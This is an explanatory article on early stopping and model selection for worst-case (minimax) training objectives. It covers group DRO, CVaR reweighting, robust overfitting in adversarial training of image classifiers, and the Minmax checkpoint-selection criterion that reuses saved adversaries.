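# Early stopping and model selection under minimax objectives

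## What does it mean to train and validate a model for the worst case?

In machine learning, early stopping means deciding when to halt a training run, and model selection means deciding which of the versions it produced to keep. Both decisions usually rest on the model's average error on data held back from training. A minimax objective replaces the average with a worst case. The designer specifies a range of conditions that the model might meet, a second procedure searches that range for the condition in which the model does worst, and training lowers the error there. Researchers have used such objectives to make classifiers work on rare groups of people and protect image classifiers against small malicious changes to their inputs. Stopping and selection then also require a worst-case score, which is harder to obtain than an average.

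A model, for present purposes, is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, that takes an input x and predicts a label y. A loss ℓ(θ; x, y) grades one prediction, with higher values for worse ones. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label: about 0.1 if that probability is 90%, about 2.3 if it is 10%. Average-loss training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters with the lowest mean loss over n training examples:

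min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

It does this by gradient descent, making many small changes to θ, each in a direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the training data is an epoch.

Nothing in this mean prevents a model from failing badly on a few examples, provided that it does well on the many. The minimax objective adds a second player, the adversary, with parameters ψ of its own:

min_θ max_ψ L(θ, ψ)

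For any given θ, the inner maximum is the highest expected loss that the adversary can cause for that model, called its worst-case loss. The outer minimization finds the θ with the lowest worst-case loss. The "adversary" is a mathematical role and need not be a hostile person. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) traces formulations of this type back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

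The uncertainty set contains the distributions or perturbations that the adversary may choose. If it includes the distribution on which the model will be used, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the model's loss there, as Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) note in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*. If the set is too large, it may include distributions on which no model can do well, and training against those is wasted effort.

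### Three kinds of adversary

The simplest adversary picks from a fixed list of groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Hair colour and gender together give four groups, the smallest of which, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Gender correlates with hair colour in these photographs, so a classifier that relies on gender can do well on average while doing badly on blond men. Here ψ is a set of non-negative mixing weights, one per group, that sum to one. The loss is linear in these weights, so the adversary can maximise it by putting all the weight on one group, and the worst-case loss is the highest of the groups' mean losses. Training against this adversary is called group DRO, for distributionally robust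 optimisation.

Often nobody has a list of groups. The adversary can then reweight the data. Let p be the distribution that produced the examples and q some other distribution. The expected loss under q equals the expected loss under p once each example carries a weight, the likelihood ratio q/p:

E_q[ℓ] = E_p[(q/p) · ℓ]

An example with a ratio of 3 counts three times. The weights cannot be negative and must average one, but these two conditions alone would let the adversary put all the weight on the single worst example. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) therefore cap the divergence between q and p, a measure of how much the two differ. A limiting case of their scheme caps the weights at 1/α, and the worst-case loss is then the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss on the worst fraction α of the examples.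 Suppose eight of ten examples have a loss of 0.1, one has 1.0 and one has 3.0. The plain mean is 0.48. With α = 0.2, the adversary gives a weight of 5 to each of the two worst examples and 0 to the rest, so the loss is 2.0. Michel and colleagues use a more elaborate adversary, a neural language model whose parameters ψ determine the weight of every sentence in the data.

Reweighting cannot invent an example that the data lack. The third kind of adversary changes the inputs themselves, each by a small amount δ from a permitted set S. The objective that Mądry and colleagues study is

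min_θ E[max_{δ∈S} ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)]

with the maximum now inside the expectation, because the adversary chooses a separate δ for every input. A common test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with a rule that no colour value may move by more than 8/255 of its range. A person would hardly notice the difference; an ordinary classifier may get nearly every image wrong.

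A procedure that searches for a harmful δ is called an attack, and the error rate on the inputs it produces is the robust error under that attack. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point near the original image. At each step, it computes how changing each pixel would affect the loss, moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and resets any pixel that has moved beyond the permitted limit to that limit. PGD-10 takes ten such steps and PGD-40 takes forty.

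### Validation and ordinary early stopping

Machine-learning practitioners divide data into three sets. They fit the parameters θ on the training set, use the validation set to guide the choices that gradient descent does not make, and measure the finished model on the test set. The choices guided by validation include hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training begins, such as the size of each gradient step or the strength of a penalty on large parameters. They also include which checkpoint to use, where a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training.

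A separate validation set is necessary because a model can go on improving on its training examples while it gets worse on new ones, i.e., it overfits. Prechelt, in *Early Stopping*, sets out the textbook remedy:

1. Split off part of the training data, e.g. one third, for validation.
2. Train on the remainder, and every few epochs compute the mean error on the validation part.
3. Stop as soon as that error is higher than at the previous check.
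4. Keep the parameters from the previous check.

Real validation curves are more irregular than this. Prechelt plots one with 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400, and the lowest is at epoch 205. Stopping just after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, would have saved most of the training time but made validation error 1.1% higher. Slower stopping rules wait for a larger or longer rise in validation error. Over 1,296 training runs, they gave about 4% lower error on average but took about four times as long. Every rule returns the checkpoint with the lowest validation error so far, so it is enough to keep one extra copy of the parameters.

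The test set has to be kept out of both training and model selection. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) object to early stopping on test performance because it leaks information about the test set into the choice of model, so the test score no longer measures the chosen model fairly.

Training performance is an especially poor guide to choosing a model under a worst-case objective. A large network can drive its loss on every training example close to zero, which makes it near-optimal for both the average and the worst case on the training set. Sagawa and colleagues found that, with standard settings on CelebA, average-loss training and group DRO both reached at least 99.9% accuracy on the worst group in the training set but only 41.1% on the worst group in the test set. In this regime, distinguishing a robust checkpoint from a fragile one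 requires held-out data.

### When the score is itself a search

Selecting a checkpoint requires choosing which held-out score to use. As an example, we can compare two checkpoints on a hypothetical validation set of 1,000 examples, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority group.

| | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 98% | 50% | 93.2% | 50% |
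| Checkpoint B | 93% | 85% | 92.2% | 85% |

Ordinary early stopping keeps A, which is one point better on average but no better than chance on the minority if there are two classes. A has the higher average accuracy whenever the minority makes up less than 12.5% of the data. The same pattern is stronger in real models. In the CelebA experiments with a strong penalty on large parameters, average-loss training gave 95.8% average accuracy and 37.8% on the worst group, while group DRO gave 93.5% and 86.7%. Choosing between those two by average accuracy would have gained 2.3 points on average and lost almost 49 on the worst group.

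So the validation score should match the objective. Michel and colleagues make this point about stopping in particular: average validation loss is the wrong signal for a model that never had the average as its target. The difficulty lies in computing the right one. For an average-loss objective the score is a plain mean, available after one pass over the validation set, and if those examples are representative, the only error in it is sampling noise. The worst-case score of a checkpoint θ is

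max_ψ L_valid(θ, ψ)

where L_valid is the loss on validation data, and this is the answer to an optimisation problem. How hard the problem is depends on the adversary. With a fixed list of groups it is trivial: compute each group's mean and take the highest. CVaR is hardly worse, since one can sort the validation losses and average the top fraction α. In both cases the maximum on the validation sample is exact, although a small group may give a very noisy mean.

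No such shortcut exists in general for a neural adversary or for perturbed images. The maximum has to be found by a search, which may stop short of it. Any ψ that the search returns gives a loss no higher than the true maximum on those data, so a weak search can only make a model look more robust than it is. If the search underestimated the worst-case loss by the same amount for every checkpoint, their ranking would stay the same, but there is no reason to expect that.

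To see how far PGD might fall short of the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, which they took as evidence that attacks relying on gradients alone would not find much worse perturbations. They conceded that isolated, higher maxima might exist, and that one can never be certain that a given attack has found the most harmful example. The evidence is good for the networks they examined, but it does not show that the search is reliable on a network trained in some other way.

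The other obstacle is computation. Finding the worst case for each of T checkpoints means solving T separate maximisation problems, which Michel and colleagues judged too computationally demanding. Their Minmax criterion instead tests every checkpoint against adversaries saved during training.

### Training, selection and final-test adversaries

An experiment in robust training needs an adversary at three points. The training adversary supplies the losses the model learns from. The selection adversary produces the validation score used to choose which checkpoint or setting to keep, and the final-test adversary produces the reported result. All three can be the same procedure, but often they are not.

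In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained against PGD-10, picked the checkpoint by accuracy under PGD-40 on 1,024 images set aside from the training set, and measured the chosen model with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. Computing time explains much of this arrangement. The training attack must run on every batch of images, the selection attack once per epoch on a small sample, and the final attack perhaps only once. AutoAttack was slow enough that in one set of comparisons they ran it only at the last epoch and at the epoch PGD-40 had already selected. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) instead used a seven-step PGD attack for both training and early stopping, with five random restarts for early stopping. Its final evaluation used a twenty-step version with ten restarts, plus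 AutoAttack.

The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two models. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, compared training methods that push a classifier's decision boundaries away from the data. They chose checkpoints with a 20-step PGD attack on 1,024 validation images. They then tested the final models with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, and separately with one of the four, an improved form of PGD called APGD-CE. One model classified 49.26% of the test images correctly under APGD-CE but only 0.13% under AutoAttack. Another scored 33.52% and 33.24%. A robust error figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which attack produced it. Selecting between these two models by APGD-CE alone would have favored the first, which has almost no robustness to the full ensemble.

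With fixed groups, the three adversaries can share one list of groups and differ only in whether they use training, validation or test examples. Without group labels, they may have little in common. Michel and colleagues took sentences from film reviews and put the words "so ," in front of 95% of the negative ones and 5% of the positive ones, so that a classifier could use the phrase as a shortcut. The training adversary was a language model that reweighted sentences, and the selection adversaries were saved copies of it. The final test was accuracy on the worst of four groups, defined by sentiment and the presence of the phrase. Neither the training nor the selection adversaries had access to these groups. (Selection that does use the group labels is called the group-label oracle, and it is a reference point for methods that lack them.) In such a design, the validation score can mislead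 even if the search finds the worst reweighting the language model can express, because that reweighting may not resemble the group that determines the final test score.

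## How much does stopping early improve a robust model?

Keeping the right checkpoint can lower the robust error of classifiers trained against perturbed images by several points, and in one well-known comparison it helped as much as a new training method. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against PGD-10, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first drop, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling. They called this pattern robust overfitting.

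The loss of robustness did not show up in ordinary test error. On unperturbed images, the error was 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint and 13.4% at the end of training, so choosing a checkpoint by ordinary accuracy would have slightly favored the less robust model. Practitioners often train ordinary networks for as long as they can because test loss tends to keep falling along with training loss, but in adversarial training, continuing for that long can make the model less robust.

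Rice and colleagues found the same rise on three other image collections and with two kinds of limit on the perturbation. One caps the change to each colour value separately, as before. The other caps the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values.

| Robust test error | Limit per colour value: best | End | Limit on overall size: best | End |
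|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 71.9% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 62.7% | 85.5% | 63.0% | 94.8% |

The "best" figures are somewhat optimistic because the best epoch was chosen using the test set. For ImageNet, the experimenters continued training models that another group had already released. Under the per-value limit, the model's robust error started at 66.4%, fell to 62.7% at its best epoch, and averaged 85.5% over the last five, with a standard deviation of almost nine points. Most of the 22.8-point rise from the best epoch to the last five therefore came from training beyond where the original developers stopped. The best epoch was 3.7 points better than the released model.

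Since the minimum on CIFAR-10 follows the first drop in learning rate, a gentler schedule might seem to be a remedy. It was not. Smoother schedules still led to overfitting, and their best checkpoints were worse than the best one under the abrupt schedule. A short enough run can avoid the problem. With a one-step attack and a schedule of 50 epochs, a network finished at 53.2%, about level with the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run (53.7%). But somebody has to choose the 50: fewer epochs gave a weaker model and more brought the overfitting back. (One-step attacks also carry a risk of catastrophic overfitting, a collapse of robustness to stronger attacks that the training loss does not reveal, as *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes.)

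### The comparison with TRADES

An effect of this size can distort comparisons between training methods. TRADES (2019) adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Its published robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, which researchers generally regarded as a substantial improvement over plain PGD training. According to Rice and colleagues, that result came from an earlier checkpoint that performed best on the test set. The public TRADES code stopped training at epoch 76, one epoch after the first drop in learning rate. When Rice and colleagues ran the method to the end, robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6%.

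They then also used the test set to choose a checkpoint from plain PGD training. With the same network and the same 20-step attack, that checkpoint reached 42.3%, slightly better than the published TRADES result. The last PGD checkpoint was about eight points worse than the published score, a gap that the choice of checkpoint alone could explain.

### Choosing without the test set

All of these minima come from the test set. To see what an honest procedure would achieve, Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 images from the CIFAR-10 training set, trained a smaller network on the rest, and used robust error on the 1,000 to choose the checkpoint. It had a robust test error of 46.9%. The test-set oracle's choice had 46.7%. (Both are higher than 43.2% mainly because the network was smaller.)

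An error rate near 47% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a loss of only 0.2 points may look surprising. Part of the explanation must be that every checkpoint is evaluated on the same images, so some of the sampling noise is common to all of them and does not affect their ranking. Checkpoints close to the minimum are probably also about equally good, so missing the best by an epoch or two increases the error only slightly. However, this was one run on one network, so it does not show how much the gap varies.

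Conditions were also unusually favourable. The perturbation set is known in advance and is the same in training, validation and testing. The attack needs only a few gradient steps per image, so it is practical to rerun it for every checkpoint, and each checkpoint is scored on perturbations designed against it. Finally, the adversary perturbs every validation image, so the score is based on all 1,000, whereas a worst-group score may be based on a few dozen examples.

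Other ways of limiting overfitting did no better than early stopping, even with their best settings. Penalizing large parameters gave a robust error of 53.0% or 55.2% at the end of training, depending on the type of penalty. Blanking out a random square of each training image gave 48.8%, and blending pairs of images gave 49.1%. Combining any of these methods with a test-set oracle brought the error to between 46.3% and 48.6%, close to the 46.7% from the oracle alone.

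The exception was adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which gave a robust error of 40.2% at the best epoch. Robust error still varied widely between epochs, averaging 47.1% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points over the last five. The lowest of many noisy test results is likely to understate the error, so 40.2% is less reliable than 46.9%.

### Stopping early when the adversary chooses groups

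With a fixed list of groups, long training creates a different problem: the training loss stops distinguishing one group from another. The reason lies in the updates that Sagawa and colleagues use for group DRO. For each training example from group g, with loss ℓ, the procedure does two things:

1. It multiplies the group's weight q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size, and rescales all the weights so that they sum to one.
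2. It changes the model parameters θ by −η_θ q_g ∇ℓ, i.e. a step that lowers the loss, scaled by the group's weight.

Once a large network fits its training data almost perfectly, as it did on CelebA, exp(η_q ℓ) is close to one for every example, so the weights barely change. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is also close to zero, so multiplying it by a larger weight has little effect. Neither the weight update nor the gradient update can then correct poor accuracy on new photographs of blond men.

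Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the network from fully fitting the training data, either by training for much less time or by strengthening the penalty on large parameters. Besides CelebA, they used Waterbirds and MultiNLI. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds so that 95% of waterbirds appeared over water. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs that a model must classify as entailment, contradiction or neither, and words such as "never" are unusually common in the contradictions. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in the test set.

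| Worst-group accuracy | Average loss, long training | Average loss, short training | Group DRO, long training | Group DRO, short training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 6.7% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 25.0% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.0% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Short training raised worst-group accuracy by 9 to 47 points for group DRO and lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 4.2 points. For average-loss training, it reduced worst-group accuracy on the two image datasets. A network that cannot yet fit everything has to get some examples wrong, and the average loss is lowest if those come from a rare group. After one epoch on Waterbirds, a network trained this way classified only 7.1% of its worst group correctly, even in the training set. Stopping early therefore helps when the objective already puts weight on the worst group, and can hurt when it does not.

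After 300 epochs on Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was still 17 points higher than that of average-loss training, so group DRO had not lost all of its signal there. The adversary may have influenced the model early in training, when the losses were still large. A strong parameter penalty raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy further, to 84.6%, but stronger penalties did not help on MultiNLI.

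Even with that penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To compensate, the experimenters added C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a tunable constant. This adjustment raises the loss more for smaller groups. It increased worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

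"Early stopping" in these comparisons meant training for a length fixed beforehand. The short runs lasted one epoch for images and three for text, while the long runs lasted 50 to 300 epochs for images and 20 for text. The comparisons show the value of short training but do not test a rule for choosing a checkpoint. In a separate benchmark, Sagawa and colleagues did choose the epoch and other settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. Group DRO then reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average-loss training, selected the same way, reached 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4%, so good selection did not make up for the wrong objective. The Waterbirds validation set was also more balanced than the training set, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be noisier on a skewed one.

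### How extra data moves the stopping point

If overfitting comes from fitting a limited training set too closely, a larger set should delay it. Wang and colleagues tested this for perturbed images by adding images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to CIFAR-10. They kept the number of training steps the same however many images they added. In the following runs of 400 epochs, the best epoch is the one with the highest PGD-40 accuracy on validation images.

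| Generated images | Best epoch | AutoAttack accuracy at best epoch | At last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 20 million | 399 | 64.27% | 64.16% |

As more generated images are added, the best epoch moves steadily later, and the accuracy lost by training to the end falls from nine points to almost nothing at 500,000 images. Another series, with larger batches, showed the same trend. Without generated images, the best epoch was 86 of 400, and training to the end lowered accuracy by 9.7 points. With 20 million, the best epoch was 370, and the last checkpoint was 0.15 points better than the chosen one. Training for 2,400 epochs then raised accuracy to 67.3%, whereas without generated images, doubling the run to 800 epochs made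 even the best checkpoint slightly worse.

Memorising is much harder with generated images because the network sees each one far fewer times. In that series, about 40,000 images in each epoch, or four fifths, were generated. Over 400 epochs, that is about 16 million draws from a stock of 20 million, so the network saw each generated image less than once on average. Without the generator, it saw each of its roughly 50,000 images 400 times.

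Early stopping and extra data are not equal substitutes, however. Stopping at epoch 86 avoided a 9.7-point loss from further training, and the generated images added another nine points. Wang and colleagues still kept early stopping as a default, which is sensible because it did no noticeable harm when data were plentiful. Later work used much more data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.71% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on 500 million samples, with seven synthetic images for every original one.

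### Does robust overfitting persist, and what causes it?

In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) still describe robust overfitting as a known weakness of adversarial training, and they consider diffusion-generated data arguably the most effective remedy so far. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) reports a related problem in adversarial prompt tuning, which adapts a model that links images to text by learning a prompt for it. A gap appeared between robust loss on the classes in the tuning data and robust loss on classes absent from it, at every learning rate tried and for runs of 50 to 200 epochs. This is a failure to generalise to new classes, which is not quite the same as error rising over time, but changing the length of training did not remove it.

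Robustness can also decline during training without an adversary. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, studied ordinary training and natural corruptions such as blur and noise. The layers nearest the input responded most consistently to corrupted images early in training and less so later. Freezing only those layers early, in effect early stopping for part of the network, raised accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 39.2% to 42.5%.

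The cause is less settled. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists explanations based on training stability, training dynamics and the complexity of what a network must represent. Two recent proposals are more specific about what changes after the best checkpoint.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, attribute the decline to the network losing features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help a network rule out every CIFAR-10 class except car and truck, but they also raise the score for "truck" when the correct answer is "car". Standard labels put all the probability on one class, so once the training loss is small, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels. To test this explanation, Wei, Guo and Wang measured how similar the features behind different classes' scores were on attacked test images.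 The similarity rose until the best checkpoint, at epoch 108 of 200, and had fallen by the end.

This account fits two other observations. Overfitting was mild with a perturbation limit of 2/255 and severe with 8/255, where the robust loss favors dropping shared features more strongly. It was also much weaker when a second network, the teacher, supplied labels that spread some probability over similar classes. The evidence is mostly correlational, though. Softer labels change more than the use of shared features, so this result does not establish that dropping those features causes the overfitting.

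Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the cause to particular training images. They trained 60 models of each architecture, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and looked for images that all 60 misclassified under attack at each model's most robust epoch. They found 5,217 such images out of 50,000 for a ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a much larger network. A network that cannot find a robust feature in such an image can still lower its loss by memorising the image's noise, which makes the network easier to attack on other images. They proved a version of this for a two-layer network that cannot represent one of the useful features. Its robust test error goes to zero if it can learn every training example robustly, but with a small number of unlearnable examples the error ends up at about one half or more, which is no better than guessing between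 the two classes.

The proof depends on a very simplified network, but Lee and Chung also tested the suspected cause directly by replacing up to 20% of the learnable CIFAR-10 images in a training set with unlearnable ones. Robust overfitting worsened as the share of unlearnable images grew, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. Larger networks have fewer unlearnable images but still overfit badly in the experiments of Rice and colleagues. This is compatible with the theory because the theorem needs only a few such images.

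There are also conditions under which stopping should be unnecessary. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed a simplified transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how much weight to give each one. They proved that it can drive robust training loss almost to zero and still have a robust test error of at most

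exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

where C is a constant, d is the number of dimensions of each patch, SNR is the ratio of signal to noise, τ is the size of the perturbation and ‖μ‖ is the strength of the signal. The bound is tiny when the signal is strong, and becomes useless as τ approaches ‖μ‖. In their data, every example contains a clear signal that the network can learn. This resembles the harmless case in Lee and Chung's theorem, and real image collections evidently do not always meet it.

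None of these explanations predicts the best epoch in advance, so a validation set is still necessary. But they do affect the choice of a teacher. Lee and Chung found that a teacher saved at its most robust epoch reduced overfitting in the network it taught, while one saved at the end of training increased it. They also compared two robust teachers across five training methods. Students of the teacher that was confident about the unlearnable images lost an average of 7.23 points of robust accuracy between their best and last epochs, compared with 0.53 points for students of the teacher that was uncertain about them. Across a wider set of public models, a teacher's AutoAttack accuracy was negatively correlated with its student's robustness, so picking the teacher with the best robust score would tend to produce a less robust student.

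## How can held-out data rank checkpoints by their worst case?

When the adversary is a neural language model, finding one checkpoint's worst case from scratch requires training a new language model against that checkpoint. The Minmax criterion of Michel and colleagues avoids this by reusing adversaries saved during robust training. The classifier and the adversary learn together, so saving both at regular intervals produces a pool of adversaries along with the classifier checkpoints. Each checkpoint is then evaluated against every adversary in the pool.

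### From single scores to a ranking

A language model with parameters ψ assigns a probability q_ψ(x, y) to every labelled sentence. Before robust training starts, Michel and colleagues fit this model to general text and then to the sentences of the task, without any reweighting. They call the resulting parameters ψ0. The weight of a sentence under a later adversary is its new probability divided by its probability under ψ0. (Strictly, the true data distribution p belongs in the denominator, but nobody knows p, so q_ψ0 takes its place.) On n held-out sentences, the loss of checkpoint θ under adversary ψ is

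L_valid(θ, ψ) = (1/n) Σᵢ [q_ψ(xᵢ, yᵢ) / q_ψ0(xᵢ, yᵢ)] · ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Under ψ0 every weight is one, and the formula gives the ordinary average loss. The criterion then works as follows:

1. Train the classifier and the adversary together, and save both at T points, which gives θ1 to θT and ψ1 to ψT. Add ψ0 to the pool.
2. Remove any adversary that has moved too far from the data.
3. For each checkpoint, compute the held-out loss under every remaining adversary and take the highest.
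4. Keep the checkpoint for which this highest loss is lowest.

In symbols, the choice is

θ* = argmin_{θ ∈ {θ1, …, θT}} max_{ψ ∈ {ψ0, …, ψT}} L_valid(θ, ψ)

In the film-review experiment, training ran for 50 epochs with validation after each one, which gives 50 checkpoints, 51 adversaries and 2,550 scores. Computing all the scores takes 101 passes over the validation data, one for each checkpoint's losses and one for each adversary's weights. Each score is the mean, over the validation examples, of loss times weight. Running a fresh search for an adversary at every checkpoint would instead need 50 separate training runs. However, the pool may not contain the worst adversary for a given checkpoint, and a newly trained one might come closer to it.

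The table shows a made-up run with three checkpoints. Each entry is a checkpoint's error rate on held-out data, reweighted by the adversary at the top of the column.

| | ψ0 (plain average) | ψ1 | ψ2 | ψ3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| θ2 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| θ3 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Different rules reduce this table to different scores:

| Rule | θ1 | θ2 | θ3 | Choice |
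|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (ψ0 only) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | θ3 |
| Each checkpoint's own adversary | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | θ3 |
| Full Minmax | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.70 | θ2 |
| Full Minmax without ψ3 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.70 | θ1 |

Average error falls throughout the run, so ordinary early stopping keeps θ3. Testing each checkpoint only against the adversary saved with it also favors θ3, because the measured worst-case error falls from 0.45 to 0.25 and training appears to improve steadily. But θ3 has an error of 0.70 under ψ1, the adversary saved two checkpoints earlier.

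The last column suggests how this could happen. ψ3 does a lot of damage to θ1 and θ2 but little to θ3, as one would expect if θ3 had just learned the examples that ψ3 emphasises and become worse on some of those that ψ1 and ψ2 emphasise. When both players learn at once, an old weakness can return after the adversary has shifted its emphasis to other examples. A checkpoint's own adversary may then miss the weakness, while an older one in the pool still exposes it.

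Full Minmax compares the highest entry in each row and picks θ2, whose maximum is only 0.05 lower than θ1's. Without the ψ3 column, θ1 would have the lowest maximum, so the choice between the two depends on whether ψ3 belongs in the uncertainty set.

### Which adversaries belong in the pool?

Only the highest loss counts, so a single extreme adversary can determine the entire ranking. Adversaries can be extreme because training does not strictly confine them to the uncertainty set. In theory, the set has a hard limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the adversary's distribution and the data. Enforcing that limit on a large language model is intractable, so Michel and colleagues replace it with a softer penalty. The adversary then learns to model the training data with each sentence weighted in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the classifier's loss on the sentence and τ is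 the temperature. They mostly used τ = 0.01, at which a sentence whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight.

The limit therefore has to come back at selection time, as a filter. If rᵢ is the weight of validation example i, an estimate of the divergence is

KL ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ log rᵢ

with natural logarithms. It is zero if every weight is one, and grows as the weight gathers on fewer examples. Michel and colleagues reject every adversary for which it exceeds log 10, about 2.3.

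To see where this number comes from, take an adversary that selects a fraction α of the validation set and ignores the rest. The weights must average one, so each selected example has a weight of 1/α and every other example has a weight of zero. Since r log r goes to zero as r does, the ignored examples contribute nothing, and

KL = α · (1/α) · log(1/α) = log(1/α)

An adversary of this type passes a threshold κ if log(1/α) ≤ κ, which means α ≥ e^(−κ). With κ = log 10, it may select any subset containing at least a tenth of the data. If ψ3 in the example had put all its weight evenly on 5% of the sentences, its divergence would be log 20, about 3.0. The filter would then remove it, and full Minmax would switch from θ2 to θ1.

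(The paper's appendix gives the divergence as log α, which is negative for any α below one and so cannot be right. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, repeats the slip. The minimum fraction that both derive, 1/e^κ, is correct.)

The rule of "10% or more" holds only for adversaries that spread their weight evenly over the examples they select. Suppose instead that an adversary gives a weight of 50 to 1% of the examples and about 0.5 to all the others. Its divergence is about 1.6, well below the threshold, yet that 1% receives half of the total weight. In a validation set of 1,000 sentences, ten sentences would account for half the weight in the score.

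The filter can also be too strict. In the film-review task, positive reviews that begin with "so ," make up about 2.5% of the data. An adversary that spread all its weight evenly over this group would be the ideal test for the shortcut, but its divergence is log 40, about 3.7, so the filter would reject it. An admissible adversary can place at most about 77% of its weight on the group. That is still enough to expose a classifier that gets the group wrong, though the rest of the score comes from other sentences.

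Michel and colleagues tested how much the exact threshold matters by varying it on the film reviews, with three learning rates for the adversary and five runs for each. The result was more sensitive to the threshold when the adversary's learning rate was higher, but anything between log 5 and log 20 seemed to work, which corresponds to minimum fractions of 20% and 5%. They judged each threshold by the selected model's worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. The selection rule does not use these labels, but someone without them for a new dataset could not repeat this check of its one fixed constant. The evidence for that constant also comes from only one artificial task.

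The weights are another source of error, because they average one on the validation data only if q_ψ0 describes those data well, and a language model fitted to a modest number of sentences may not. An adversary whose weights average two doubles the loss of every checkpoint. This doesn't change how that adversary orders the checkpoints, but it makes the adversary more likely to supply the maximum for all of them, in which case the others in the pool hardly affect the ranking. The filter does not reliably catch such an adversary, because the estimate is only 2 log 2, or about 1.4, when every weight is exactly two.

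### Greedy-Minmax

Full Minmax cannot discard any checkpoint until the last adversary has arrived, and it must store about T(d_model + d_adv) numbers, where d_model and d_adv are the parameter counts of the classifier and the adversary. Michel and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-Minmax, which keeps only the best checkpoint so far. When a new checkpoint and a new adversary arrive, it scores the new checkpoint and the current best against all the adversaries so far and keeps whichever has the lower maximum score.

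It also stores no old adversaries. An adversary affects the score only through the weights that it gives to the n validation examples, so those n numbers can replace its parameters. Storage falls to 2d_model + Tn. For a classifier and an adversary with 100 million parameters each, 50 checkpoints and 10,000 validation examples, full Minmax needs 10 billion numbers and Greedy-Minmax about 200 million. (The adversary still in training adds another 100 million.)

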